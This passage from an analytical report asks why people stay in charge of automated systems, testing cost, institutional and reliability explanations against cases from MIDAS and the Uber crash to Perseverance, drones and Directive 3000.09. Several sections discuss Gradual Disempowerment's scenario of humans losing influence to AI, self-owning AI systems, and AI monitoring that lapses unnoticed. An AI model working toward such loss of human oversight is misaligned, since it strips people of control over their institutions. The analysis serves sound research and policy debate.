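A faultless machine would make the corrective role pointless. Crootof and colleagues imagine a program that estimates the risk of a medical treatment, assuming the patient can have a blood transfusion. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and would refuse a transfusion can adjust the estimate, but so could a program with the same information. The resilience role would mostly disappear too, since a machine that never fails causes no emergencies of its own.

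Several of the other roles would remain. If a person is there to slow decisions down, a faster machine makes that person more necessary. Crootof and colleagues point out that a regulator may want a human in the loop for the sake of other values, regardless of performance or even in order to reduce it. The cost explanation covers only engineering, running costs, wages and accidents, so it cannot explain why someone would be included to make the system perform worse.

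The list shows what a person could be for, but not how many real posts exist for each reason. Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers rarely say which role they have in mind. Many add a person to supply whatever the algorithm lacks, without asking whether the two will work well together. The professors call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They also describe laws that discourage or prohibit a human in the loop, so the law doesn't always favour keeping people.

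Reasons can also be hard to separate in practice. Michigan once used a program called MIDAS to detect fraud in unemployment claims. Crootof and colleagues recount that it accused people of fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without human involvement. An audit later found that 93% of its findings were wrong, and that 44% were still wrong where a person had reviewed the case. After a lawsuit, the state committed to involving a person in every finding of fraud.

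That commitment is embedding by rule, but it began as a response to MIDAS's errors. If an accurate program replaced MIDAS, Michigan might drop the requirement, which would mean that the reason for it had been reliability. The state might instead keep it because someone accused of fraud should be able to put their case to a person, and only that outcome would support the institutional explanation.

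Professional pride can have a similar effect. Mindell guessed that the US military would insist more firmly on human approval before weapons are released, because officers who no longer fly the aircraft worry about what is left for them to do. Deciding whom to kill, and when, would give them important work. In Crootof and colleagues' terms, the approving officer would fill both an accountability role and a "warm body" role.

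### Blame without control

Institutions often want a person who can answer for what happens. Bradshaw and colleagues observe that society holds only people responsible for consequences, and that only people decide how much authority to delegate to a machine. But the responsible person may have had little influence over the machine.

Elish, an anthropologist, calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a complex automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure that was largely outside their control, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish writes that this can happen accidentally or intentionally.

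One of her cases is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car struck in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as she crossed the road with her bicycle. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Uber's software failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian, and the Volvo's built-in safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time, were off whenever that software was driving. Even so, the local police chief soon told a reporter that Uber would likely not be at fault, and did not rule out charges against the driver.

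Elish wrote before the case was over. In 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). The board added that Uber's decisions contributed, including its failure to address the complacency automation produces in operators. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

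The case fits the concept imperfectly, because Vasquez could have braked and Uber was not responsible for her phone use. But Uber designed her job as well as the car, and the job was the kind the National Research Council had described in 1983, with a great deal of responsibility and very little to do. Elish argues that people are bad at taking over suddenly from a machine that has been doing the work.

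If operators tend to get the blame, a company has a reason unrelated to safety to keep one. Shifting the blame doesn't reduce the injury's cost to society, so this reason belongs with the rules about liability and outside the narrow cost explanation. But a company can't rely on operators being blamed. Elish gives the counterexample of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s that gave patients massive overdoses. Its display indicated that it had not delivered the dose when it had. Months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public.

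### Whether embedding by purpose is trivial

A critic could accept all three premises of embedding by purpose and still object that it doesn't show who keeps a job. A passenger who types an address into a driverless taxi sets the taxi's aim and receives the result by arriving. If that is enough, embedding by purpose holds for every taxi, with or without a driver.

The best reply is that people can state some aims in advance and not others. The passenger knows the address before the ride starts. Exploration is different. James Kinsey, an engineer at Woods Hole, tried to program undersea vehicles to follow faint traces in the water to hot springs on the seabed. Mindell reports that Kinsey came to doubt the plan, because oceanographers' tasks are poorly defined and a program's assumptions may not suit what people see when they get there. When each finding changes what the scientists want to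 know next, they have to keep setting new tasks throughout the expedition. Embedding by purpose then has some content, because it implies that people will do more of the work where the aim depends on what the machine finds.

Even a taxi ride involves choices beyond the destination. Mindell said that speed, fuel economy and safety often conflict on a drive to the grocery store, and somebody has to decide between them. He thought it might as well be the traveller as "somebody behind closed doors". But a company can make that choice once for its entire fleet, and neither its managers nor the passenger needs to be able to drive.

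The reply therefore doesn't fully support Mindell's argument. A machine's purpose ensures that it has a customer, but a specialist's role is protected only where customers can't say what they want until the work is under way and need the specialist's help to say it.

### Whether Mindell chose unusual cases

The historical argument has a different weakness, because Mindell's examples end in 2015 and lean towards expensive expeditions. He told IEEE Spectrum that the book has 30 to 40 of them and that human judgment tempers the autonomy in every one. Many involve a few very expensive machines, and the cost explanation also predicts that people will stay involved with those. Kinsey says oceanographers keep track of their vehicles because people like to know where their things are, "especially when they pay a lot of money for" them, which suggests they would take less trouble over a cheap vehicle.

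Mindell chose these cases because the record there is longer than anywhere else. People have had to use robots in the deep sea and in space for 30 or 40 years, since they often couldn't go themselves. One could add that danger and distance give engineers the strongest motive to hand control to a machine. If people stayed involved even there, they might be expected to stay involved on an ordinary street.

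That addition is less persuasive than it looks, because remote control can take people off a dangerous site without making the machine more independent. Mindell himself told Dizikes that better communications had made fully automated submersibles less useful. A cheap, fast link makes it easier to keep a person in charge, regardless of what institutions want.

Mindell's examples also include airliners, which are numerous and commercial, and the space shuttle. NASA had already paid for a system that could land the shuttle automatically, so development costs were no longer an obstacle. According to Mindell, the astronauts never used it, and the commander landed by hand, following cues that the same system displayed. The cost explanation can still account for this. The crew was on board anyway, so an automatic landing would have saved no wages, and Mindell says the astronauts may never have had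 a chance to test the system.

The best defence of the sample is the pattern Mindell says recurs in it. Engineers design for full autonomy in the laboratory, then add human controls when the machine is used where lives and money are at stake, because they hadn't foreseen everything it would encounter. The pattern doesn't require the machine to be rare or expensive, but it does depend on how much the software can handle, which has changed since 2015. Mindell also forecast that cars would follow the pattern, when his sample did not yet include self-driving cars in commercial service.

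## What would tell the two explanations apart

Newer cases can settle more than Mindell's could, but only where the explanations predict different outcomes. Every explanation accounts for the fact that someone still watches the machine, so that fact doesn't help us choose between them.

### Five tests

The answers to five questions should depend on which explanation is right.

| Question | Cost explanation | Institutional explanation | Reliability explanation |
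|---|---|---|---|
| Does the number of people per machine fall as fleets grow and prices fall? | Yes | Not below what a rule requires | Only if the machines also get better |
| Does the same machine keep more people where rules are stricter? | No, if wages and accident costs are the same | Yes | No, if working conditions are the same |
| When a rule is lifted and costs stay the same, do the people leave? | No | Yes | No |
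| What do the remaining people do? | Work that comes up too rarely to be worth automating | Set aims, approve, sign off and answer for results | Whatever the machine does badly |
| Do they improve the outcome? | Yes, by enough to justify their pay | Not necessarily | Yes, and no available machine could replace them |

The institutional answers mostly describe embedding by rule, since embedding by purpose doesn't predict whether anyone pilots or monitors the machine.

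A larger fleet makes the break-even condition easier to meet, but a rule that requires a pilot for every aircraft applies to a fleet of any size. A steady fall in the number of people per machine would therefore count against embedding by rule. It wouldn't distinguish cost from reliability, because a larger fleet also records more rare situations, which engineers can use to improve the machine. To distinguish them, we would need to know whether a machine that can do the specialist's part already exists but costs more than anyone will pay.

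If the number hasn't fallen yet, that is weaker evidence, because organisations change slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) notes that electricity barely affected productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Specialists who still have their jobs a few years after automation became affordable may owe them to a similar delay.

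Comparisons between places can mislead because those with strict rules may also have higher wages or busier roads. The best comparison would be one company running the same machine under two sets of rules in similar conditions.

A rule change is more informative, because the machine, the place and the wages stay the same. If a company dismisses its supervisors within months of a repeal, the rule was keeping them there. Cost still explains why the company wanted to dismiss them, since it must have expected to save money. If the supervisors stay, the reason is probably cost or reliability.

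Evidence about what the remaining people do, and whether it helps, can also rule out some explanations. The cost of automation can't explain why a person is kept only to sign, because software can produce a signature for almost nothing. If someone's presence makes no difference to the results, reliability can't explain why they are there. Finding that someone does improve the results proves less, since a pilot who prevents crashes may also be there because the law requires a pilot.

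### How costs and rules affect each other

The tests are harder to apply because institutional rules set part of the cost of employing a worker. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) examines how people could lose influence over society without a sudden AI takeover. It lists minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax among the burdens on human labour, and argues that AI systems face few equivalents. Laws that protect workers can therefore make replacing them more profitable.

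Liability law has a similar effect by making companies pay for accidents. In the earlier taxi example, a company with 40 taxis per supervisor would save about $0.63 per taxi-hour by dismissing its remaining supervisors. Suppose this would cause one extra accident every ten million taxi-hours, with harm worth $10 million, or $1 per taxi-hour. The company would keep its supervisors in a country where courts make it pay for all of the harm, but where it pays for only half, it would save $0.13 per taxi-hour by dismissing them. The company minimises its costs in both countries, but since the taxis and the accidents are the same, the whole difference in staffing comes from the law.

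Costs also shape rules, because the more a company could save by automating, the more it will spend on removing a rule that prevents it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI companies already have an incentive to oppose some regulation for the sake of future profits, and that the tobacco industry used its wealth for decades to influence government policy. Suppose that automation gets cheaper, a company lobbies against a staffing rule, the legislature repeals it, and the supervisors leave. Someone who looked only at the repeal and the departures would conclude that the rule had kept the supervisors in place, while someone who compared prices with staffing would attribute the departures to cost. A rule's removal is therefore better evidence if it happened for reasons unrelated to cost, such as when a court strikes down the law over a procedural flaw.

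Large savings don't always lead institutions to change, though. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give the example of air traffic control, which is stuck with mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising.

Both explanations can account for the same human reviewer. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed an engineering lead at a retail bank whose policy requires a human in the loop for every AI system, so a person has to approve what the AI suggests. That person could be there because of the policy, or because the AI's mistakes would cost more than the checking does. The engineering lead said the bank deliberately accepts getting less out of AI in exchange for lower risk, which fits either explanation.

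One test is whether the bank keeps the approval step when checks cost more than they save. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an employee who costs $50 an hour checks 20 suggestions an hour, so each check costs $2.50. If one suggestion in 100 contains a mistake that would cost the bank $1,000, and the employee catches them all, each check saves $10 on average, and the bank would want the employee even without a policy. If a better model makes such a mistake only once in 10,000 suggestions, each check saves only 10 cents. If the bank then drops the approval step, it had been keeping it to save money, but if it keeps the step, it has some other reason, such as wanting a named person to answer for each decision. It would also matter whether a regulator expects the approval, because the bank can withdraw its own policy but not a regulator's.

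### Whether institutions are an independent cause

If institutions always dropped their oversight rules once the savings were large enough, those rules would do little more than delay the outcome that the cost explanation predicts. *AI as Normal Technology* and *Gradual Disempowerment* disagree about how far institutions can resist the pressure to cut costs.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to stay in control of AI, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI systems and specifying their tasks. They assume that AI affects the world when organisations deploy it, which gives companies, professions and lawmakers many chances to shape what it does. Many limits on AI's power are therefore outside the technology, and AI can't remove them by improving its own design. They also assume that AI alone will rarely be much more capable than people who use AI. They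 argue that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and that regulation can make companies bear the cost of accidents where the market doesn't. They cite American garment factories, steamboats and mines, where companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them pay for accidents.

This argument depends less on institutions than its conclusion suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor write that market forces will be the main driver and that regulation should strengthen them. If so, people would keep control mainly because AI fails too often without them, which is the reliability explanation supplemented by regulation.

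The weakest premise is that people will keep adding something to what AI can do alone. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a person playing chess with an AI's help can do little better than defer to it, but they think few real-world tasks are like chess. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, objects that a technology can have gradual effects without being like earlier technologies. The version on LessWrong also disputes the predictions about forecasting and persuasion, but grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably "closer to right than wrong" in doubting that the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

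*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI with the Industrial Revolution. When machines took over physical work, people moved to mental work, and the post asks what will be left for people once machines do mental work too. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people will do specification and oversight, but a machine that could do all other work well might be good at those too. In their guide, they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems start repeatedly building better versions of themselves (recursive self-improvement).

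Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need human labour. They assume that people steer these institutions deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the institutions can't function without their work, taxes and cooperation. They add that AI could replace human thinking in nearly every field, whereas earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving. Companies and states that kept people in charge would lose out to rivals that didn't. Institutions also couldn't be relied on to restrain one another, since companies can use their economic power to change the law. If these premises hold, a rule requiring a human supervisor will lose its political support after the supervisor's labour becomes replaceable.

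Embedding by purpose might also disappear. Kulveit and colleagues describe an extreme case in which almost all economic activity serves AI operations and has no relevance to human needs, and they mention that some AI systems might effectively own themselves. Such systems would nearly disprove even the weakest claim about human oversight, that every machine has a person or organisation that owns it or wants its results.

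The weakest premise here is that states stay aligned with human interests mainly because they rely on human participation, including labour. Kulveit and colleagues believe this, but admit that it is hard to recognise because nobody has seen a society without that reliance. Their best evidence is the rentier state, whose government lives on oil revenue or similar income, so it needs its citizens' taxes less and can act more independently of them. But rentier states still need people to run their ministries and armies, and they may differ from other states in other ways. Democracies also pay pensions to people who will never work again, although those people can still vote. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the assumption, which Kulveit and colleagues' paper shares with other gradual scenarios, that technological progress will continue without interruption.

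Both sides expect the human in the loop to become rarer. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a person who has to approve every action will usually end up approving them without proper checks, or that a less safe system will outcompete the one with the approver. Kulveit and colleagues expect strict oversight to put companies at a serious disadvantage. The disappearance of approvers therefore wouldn't favour either side, but we might be able to tell the explanations apart by whether safety rules survive once repealing them would be very profitable. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that regulation has worked better in transport than in social media, partly because a crash is much easier to trace to a faulty product than social harms are to a recommendation algorithm. If legislatures dropped useful staffing rules even where accidents were easy to trace, that would support Kulveit and colleagues.

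### What practitioners say

Researchers can also ask those who build and run the systems why people remain. Bosch and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, from fields including telecommunications, defence, cars, banking, energy and government. All were either adopting generative AI for software development or designing systems that contain it. A human in the loop was the default across the sample. Many interviewees expected people to move from in the loop to on the loop, but few organisations had made that change.

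A consultant who works on underwater vehicles for energy companies said that people must be in the loop at the start, but that growing confidence would allow companies to "incrementally release the human". This is the reliability explanation, since people stay until the machine has been shown to work reliably. His customers' ideal was an operator who presses one button to start the vehicle and another to give it a mission, so a person would still assign the mission. An architect of driver-assistance systems similarly expected AI to take over much of the routine checking while people continued to define the product.

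An architect of defence surveillance systems instead cited national law, which requires human responsibility for lethal autonomous decisions and so forbids a human on the loop, whatever the technology can do. He said the law was the binding constraint and would change rapidly in an active conflict. His account of the law is the clearest support in these interviews for the institutional explanation, but his forecast implies that the rule would not survive once the cost of keeping it became high.

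Stated reasons are good evidence of current policy, and anyone can check a claim about the law against the statute. But stated reasons are weaker evidence of causes. Bosch and colleagues chose interviewees for variety rather than representativeness, and heard little from legal, compliance or operations staff. An engineer may attribute staffing to confidence in the system where a lawyer would have mentioned liability. "Confidence" is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the machine isn't good enough yet or that proving it is would cost too much.

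The interviews also captured views at only one point in time, so they can't show whether organisations will make the changes their staff expect. Testing the consultant's prediction would require several years of staffing figures, while testing the defence architect's would require evidence from a country that went to war with such a law in force.

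## Deep-sea vehicles, Mars rovers and military drones: few machines and scarce specialists

Mindell's main cases come from the deep sea, space and the military, where machines go places people can't reach easily or safely. All three fields still employ many people, but for different kinds of work.

| Machine | Tasking | Execution | Monitoring | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jason, a tethered undersea vehicle, as Mindell knew it | Chief scientist on the ship | Pilot and navigator on the ship | Engineer on the ship | Scientists interpret the pictures as they arrive |
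| Perseverance, a Mars rover | Scientists choose what to study, and planners on Earth sketch the route | The rover | Engineers on Earth, after a delay | Scientists on Earth |
| A Predator or Reaper drone on patrol | Commanders | Pilot and sensor operator, by satellite | The same crew | Intelligence analysts |

### One undersea vehicle and a van full of people

Mindell joined the Deep Submergence Laboratory at Woods Hole as a junior engineer in 1988. One of its founders had helped build Alvin, a submarine that takes a pilot and two scientists to the seabed. The laboratory's newer vehicles went down on a cable while everyone stayed on the ship.

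Mindell (2015), in *Robots and Humans Are Partners, Not Adversaries*, an excerpt from his book, describes the van on the ship's deck from which people operated Jason. A pilot, a navigator and an engineer sat at control stations, and a data logger changed the videotapes and kept a record. The chief scientist usually sat directly behind the pilot and directed the dive. The van had room for another ten or twenty people, including students and film crews.

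Jason therefore had five people working on it at once, besides the ship's crew, while Alvin has room for only three. Taking people off the seabed increased the number who took part in a dive. This fits Mindell's argument that machines don't replace people one for one, although most of the spectators weren't needed to operate Jason.

The van is weaker evidence about autonomy because Jason had hardly any. Mindell calls Jason "something of a blank slate". Even when it held a constant depth, a computer on the ship made the corrections. Since Jason never worked alone, it can't show that people stay after a machine becomes autonomous.

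Mindell remembers the scientists in the van constantly discussing what the cameras and sensors showed. He likens the conversation to a seminar and says crewed submarines could never replicate it. When each picture can change what the scientists want to look at next, one of them has to be within reach of the pilot. The pilot was there because Jason couldn't steer itself.

The pilot cost little compared with ship time. Martin Bowen, who worked with Jason, compared a dive to an arcade game that takes thousand-dollar bills every few minutes instead of quarters. If a ship costs $48,000 a day, or $2,000 an hour, and a pilot costs $100 an hour, replacing the pilot with free software would save about 5% of the cost of an hour at sea. But if the software wasted more than three minutes an hour that the pilot would have used well, the lost ship time would cost more than the pilot.

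The same numbers give a company a much better reason to get rid of the ship. One way is to build vehicles that need no cable, but radio hardly penetrates seawater, so nobody can steer such a vehicle from moment to moment in the deep, and it has to do more for itself. The National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005) reported that military vehicles of the time seldom changed their own plans when something unexpected happened, and that undersea vehicles were the most advanced at doing so. In a Navy demonstration in April 2003, an undersea vehicle found surface threats with its own sensors and reported their type and position to a submarine, but people on the submarine still told it which targets to look for. Mindell pointed out that vehicles need less of this independence where people can reach them easily.

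The other way to remove the ship is to run small boats from shore, as XOCEAN did at Haddock Bank. Satellites can reach the boats because they stay on the surface. XOCEAN kept the pilots and surveyors but removed the crewed ship, the most expensive part of a survey, which the cost explanation predicts would go first.

People on shore also have less to decide during a survey than Jason's scientists did. The Hydrographic Office had decided what it wanted before the boats left, and filling gaps in the sonar coverage afterwards didn't change that, so nobody needed a chief scientist behind the pilot.

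We can't apply the first of the five tests because we don't have the number of boats per pilot for either XOCEAN or Woolpert. Neither company now has a crew at sea, but some of those jobs may have moved to desks instead of being eliminated.

### Planning a drive on Mars

Mindell's comparison of Soviet and American spacecraft is hard to reconcile with the reliability explanation. If people keep a role only because machines aren't good enough, Apollo's better computer should have left the astronauts with less to do, but it gave them more control over the landing.

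The comparison involves just two programmes, which differed in many other ways. The cost explanation can also account for Apollo. As with the space shuttle, the crew was on board anyway, so a fully automatic landing would not have saved any wages, and NASA had only six landings over which to spread the cost of developing the system.

Uncrewed spacecraft are a fairer test. The National Research Council describes an experiment on Deep Space One, a NASA probe, in which software ran the spacecraft for several days, planning its activities, diagnosing failures and making new plans to deal with them. But the planner could take hours to produce a large plan unless engineers had written shortcuts for it by hand.

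Mars is too far away for a driver on Earth to steer a rover in real time, so the rover steers itself. The planet is on average 225 million kilometres from Earth, and a radio signal takes about 12.5 minutes each way. Perseverance drove 246 metres in two and a half hours on 10 December 2025. If a driver on Earth had needed a new picture before every 5 metres, that drive would have taken about 49 exchanges and more than 20 hours of waiting for signals.

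Rover drivers therefore plan ahead. According to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), they have spent 28 years studying pictures of the terrain and reports on the rover's condition, then sketching routes as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. They send the plan through NASA's network of radio antennas, the rover carries it out, and they learn the results later. Between waypoints, Perseverance compares possible paths on its own.

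NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory operates the Perseverance rover. For the drives of 8 and 10 December, its team had Claude, a commercial AI model, plan the route instead of human planners. Claude worked from the same images and data they use, including orbital images and slope measurements. It identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples and drew a continuous path with waypoints. Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

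*Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, published by Claude's maker, Anthropic, describes the commands as written by an AI. Before anything was sent to Mars, JPL's engineers ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables to make sure the commands were compatible with its flight software. In this report's terms, Claude replaced the people who draw the route, while the engineers stayed in the loop. Their check could reveal a command that the rover's software would mishandle, but not whether the destination was worth visiting.

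People did this planning for 28 years partly because no available software could read the terrain well enough, which is the reliability explanation. The small number of rovers also matters. Two rovers that each drove every day would need only about 700 routes a year. If planning each route cost $2,000 in wages, software that perfectly replaced the planners would save $1.4 million a year, or $14 million over ten years. If the software cost $50 million to build, it would not pay for itself in that time.

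With a general model, NASA has to pay only for adapting the model to the job and checking its work, because the model's maker has already spread the development cost over millions of other users. The December drives fit the cost explanation, because route planning became a candidate for automation when development got cheaper, even though the number of rovers had not grown. They don't prove it, because the models also got better at interpreting images.

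Two demonstration drives also don't show that a rover can be run with fewer staff. In its account, NASA JPL doesn't say how long the preparation and checks took, or whether the planners had less to do that week. If the engineers spent more hours on the checks than the planners would have spent on the route, the demonstration increased the total work.

Vandi Verma, a roboticist at JPL, hopes that such tools will let rovers drive a kilometre or more with less work for their operators. She also wants the tools to search large numbers of images and point out interesting features to the scientists, who would still decide what to do about them. The scientists' next choice of rock depends on what the last one turned out to be, much as it did in Jason's van.

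### The forty people behind a drone

In 2012, the Defense Science Board found that a drone patrol commonly took about 170 people. If each worked 40 hours of the 168 in a week, about 40 would be on duty at any moment. Only two of those, the pilot and the sensor operator, control the aircraft and its camera.

A drone that flew itself perfectly would still need at least 38 of its 40 people. These 38 people do most of the jobs that the National Research Council says people still do for even a highly autonomous vehicle. They help to launch and recover the drone, interpret its sensor data, diagnose faults, manage fuel and other supplies, coordinate mission timing and authorise the use of weapons.

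Engineers had stopped treating flight as the main problem years before. The National Research Council reproduces a four-level scale of autonomy from the programme that developed the X-45, an experimental combat drone. At the lowest level, "manual operation", a person directs every function of the mission, yet "the vehicle still flies autonomously". The higher levels concern who chooses the drone's actions.

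Landing a drone by hand over a satellite link is difficult because the picture arrives late, so the armed forces have used a second crew near the runway. Automatic take-off and landing can make that crew's flying skills unnecessary, but someone still has to fuel the drone, repair it and load its weapons. The work between take-off and landing, when the drone circles and films, also stays the same.

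Drones are also too numerous for the small-fleet argument to apply as it does to rovers. In 2012 the military wanted 85 patrols in the air around the clock, or about 7.4 million flying hours over ten years, compared with 200,000 for the ten survey vehicles in the earlier calculation. If automation to replace the pilot and sensor operator cost $1 billion to develop, that would be $134 per flying hour, compared with $200 for the two of them at $100 an hour each. The remaining $66 would have to cover running costs, supervision and any extra crashes. Automation might still cost more than it saved, but not because there were too few drones.

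The analysts are harder to replace than the pilot because they have to answer open-ended questions. Schaffner (2016), in *On the Automation of Intelligence, Sensing, and Reconnaissance Systems*, contrasts finding out whether there is a vehicle at a certain place with finding out what is going on there. Software can answer the first question from a small amount of specific data, but the second has no fixed list of possible answers, and the drone's footage may suggest new questions.

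Schaffner, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, adds that a drone's task may change suddenly because of what it detects or what someone needs elsewhere. A radio antenna, by contrast, may record the same frequencies for as long as it operates. He concludes that the more a system has to adapt its task to events, the more it needs people to respond to the data as they arrive.

Schaffner's 2016 paper makes two arguments, and the one about changing aims has aged better because it doesn't depend on how good the software is. The other is a version of the reliability explanation. Schaffner held that making sense of live data in an open environment is a "uniquely human skill" and that computers can't deal with factors nobody can quantify. A commercial model has since analyzed Martian terrain well enough to plan a drive, although classifying boulders is easier than judging what three men beside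 a truck intend to do.

If software becomes able to interpret the video, changes in aims will preserve fewer jobs than Schaffner supposed. A commander will still be needed to ask new questions, but an analyst will be needed only if the commander needs help working out what to ask.

Schaffner also reports, citing a 2015 study by Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, that the only weapons then operating with a person on the loop, supervising but not approving each shot, were those that defend bases and vehicles against missiles and rockets. People are too slow to approve each shot in time, so armed forces that otherwise insisted on approval had given it up where waiting would get their own soldiers killed.

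### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US rule that might keep people in charge of armed drones is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023 (Department of Defense, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*). The revised text covers even remotely operated armed platforms, so it applies to an armed Reaper.

The central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to a 2018 US government paper, the appropriate level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. Someone must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and take care that the use is lawful, but need not control it manually.

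The directive therefore doesn't forbid weapons that select and attack targets with no further human action once a person has activated them. It requires senior officials to review such weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them, though the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. Under these rules, people must approve the weapon and decide to use it, but nobody is required to watch it afterwards.

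They explain even less about the 40 people behind a patrol, because the directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, and an unarmed drone that only films also needs pilots, mechanics and analysts.

Pentagon officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official says that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and attributes a similar principle to the directive. The armed forces may follow that practice, but the directive's 2023 text does not require it.

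The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons may have changed. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) gave January 2023 as the date of its latest update. On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered a new version within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* objected that people use "autonomous weapons" and related terms interchangeably. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. By law it must notify Congress of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons.

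The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that "respect the chain of command", and it keeps commanders accountable. It doesn't specify whether people should watch a weapon or, if so, how many.

Members of Congress want firmer rules. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS reports that the bill doesn't specify what that judgment would involve. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, said he was not very worried about the update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He would still like Congress to write into law that humans decide whether to use force.

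Senator Ruben Gallego gave NOTUS a different reason for keeping people involved. He said that without them it becomes easier to kill people, and so easier to go to war. He wants what Crootof and colleagues call friction, so a more accurate weapon would not answer his objection. His argument depends less on cost or reliability than any other argument for keeping people involved in these three fields.

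The pace of attacks also affects how much judgment a person exercises. NOTUS says that Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign in Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many officers presumably shared the work, but we couldn't tell from a rule requiring someone to approve each attack how long they had to think about it. CSIS argues that the software linking sensors, targets and weapons should itself count as a weapon system. Under that definition, the review would cover the software that suggests targets as well as the missile.

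### Cheap drones and a new command

The United States is now trying to move from a few expensive machines to many cheap ones, which should eventually make the first test possible. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to supply robotic systems to all the armed forces. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* describes this as part of a shift away from costly conventional weapons, and cites estimates that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine.

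The organisers of the Autonomous Warfare Command expect to need specialists. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that they planned to direct the armed services on career fields for robotics by 4 December, months before the command is due to start work in October 2027. New careers are consistent with the cost explanation, because a growing fleet can need more people in total even if each person looks after more drones.

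The directive wouldn't prevent that, since it sets no ratio of supervisors to drones. If staffing per drone stays high after the fleet grows, the cause must be something else, such as poor software or commanders who don't trust it.

Monitoring may even lapse without anyone deciding to end it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets. Three of the ten officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems once in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Pentagon's guidelines encourage monitoring but aren't binding. The division that helps teach them had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the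 rest.

Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage, when an official might reasonably not have known the answer. But the answers are evidence against the idea that an institution will monitor its machines simply because it is responsible for them. Where the guidelines only encourage monitoring, someone still has to find staff to do it.

### Who would stay if automation were free

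The fourth test is about what the remaining people do. One way to apply it is to imagine software that costs nothing and steers, plans routes and spots faults as well as any specialist.

Jason's pilot, navigator, engineer and data logger would then have no reason to be in the van, and Perseverance's route planners could leave too. Small fleets and expensive ship time are enough to explain why nobody had replaced these people sooner, without appealing to institutions, as long as we add that for much of the period no software could have done their jobs. The cost explanation usually predicts that people are left with rare events, but this needs adjusting here because planning a rover's route is routine work. With only two rovers, even routine work doesn't come up often enough to justify the cost of building special software for it.

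Even if the software were free, the chief scientist would stay, as would the scientists who choose Perseverance's next rock and the commander who wants to know what is happening in a village. Their aims change as results arrive, and they would still have to decide what they want. Mindell is right that this embedding by purpose involves more than giving an order at the start. But it explains the presence of only one of the five people working in Jason's van, the chief scientist, who was an expert on the seabed and didn't have to know how to drive the vehicle.

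Drone crews are harder to classify this way. Cost poorly explains why the drones still have pilots, because the fleet is so large, and the directive doesn't require pilots. Mechanics would stay until machines could do physical repairs. Analysts might stay or go, depending on how much of their work is answering questions rather than helping commanders decide what to ask.

Even the scientists' share could change. If Verma's tools sort the images first, the scientists will choose from features the software has already selected, and they may never see the rocks it left out.

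## Airliners and trains: when the operator leaves and when not

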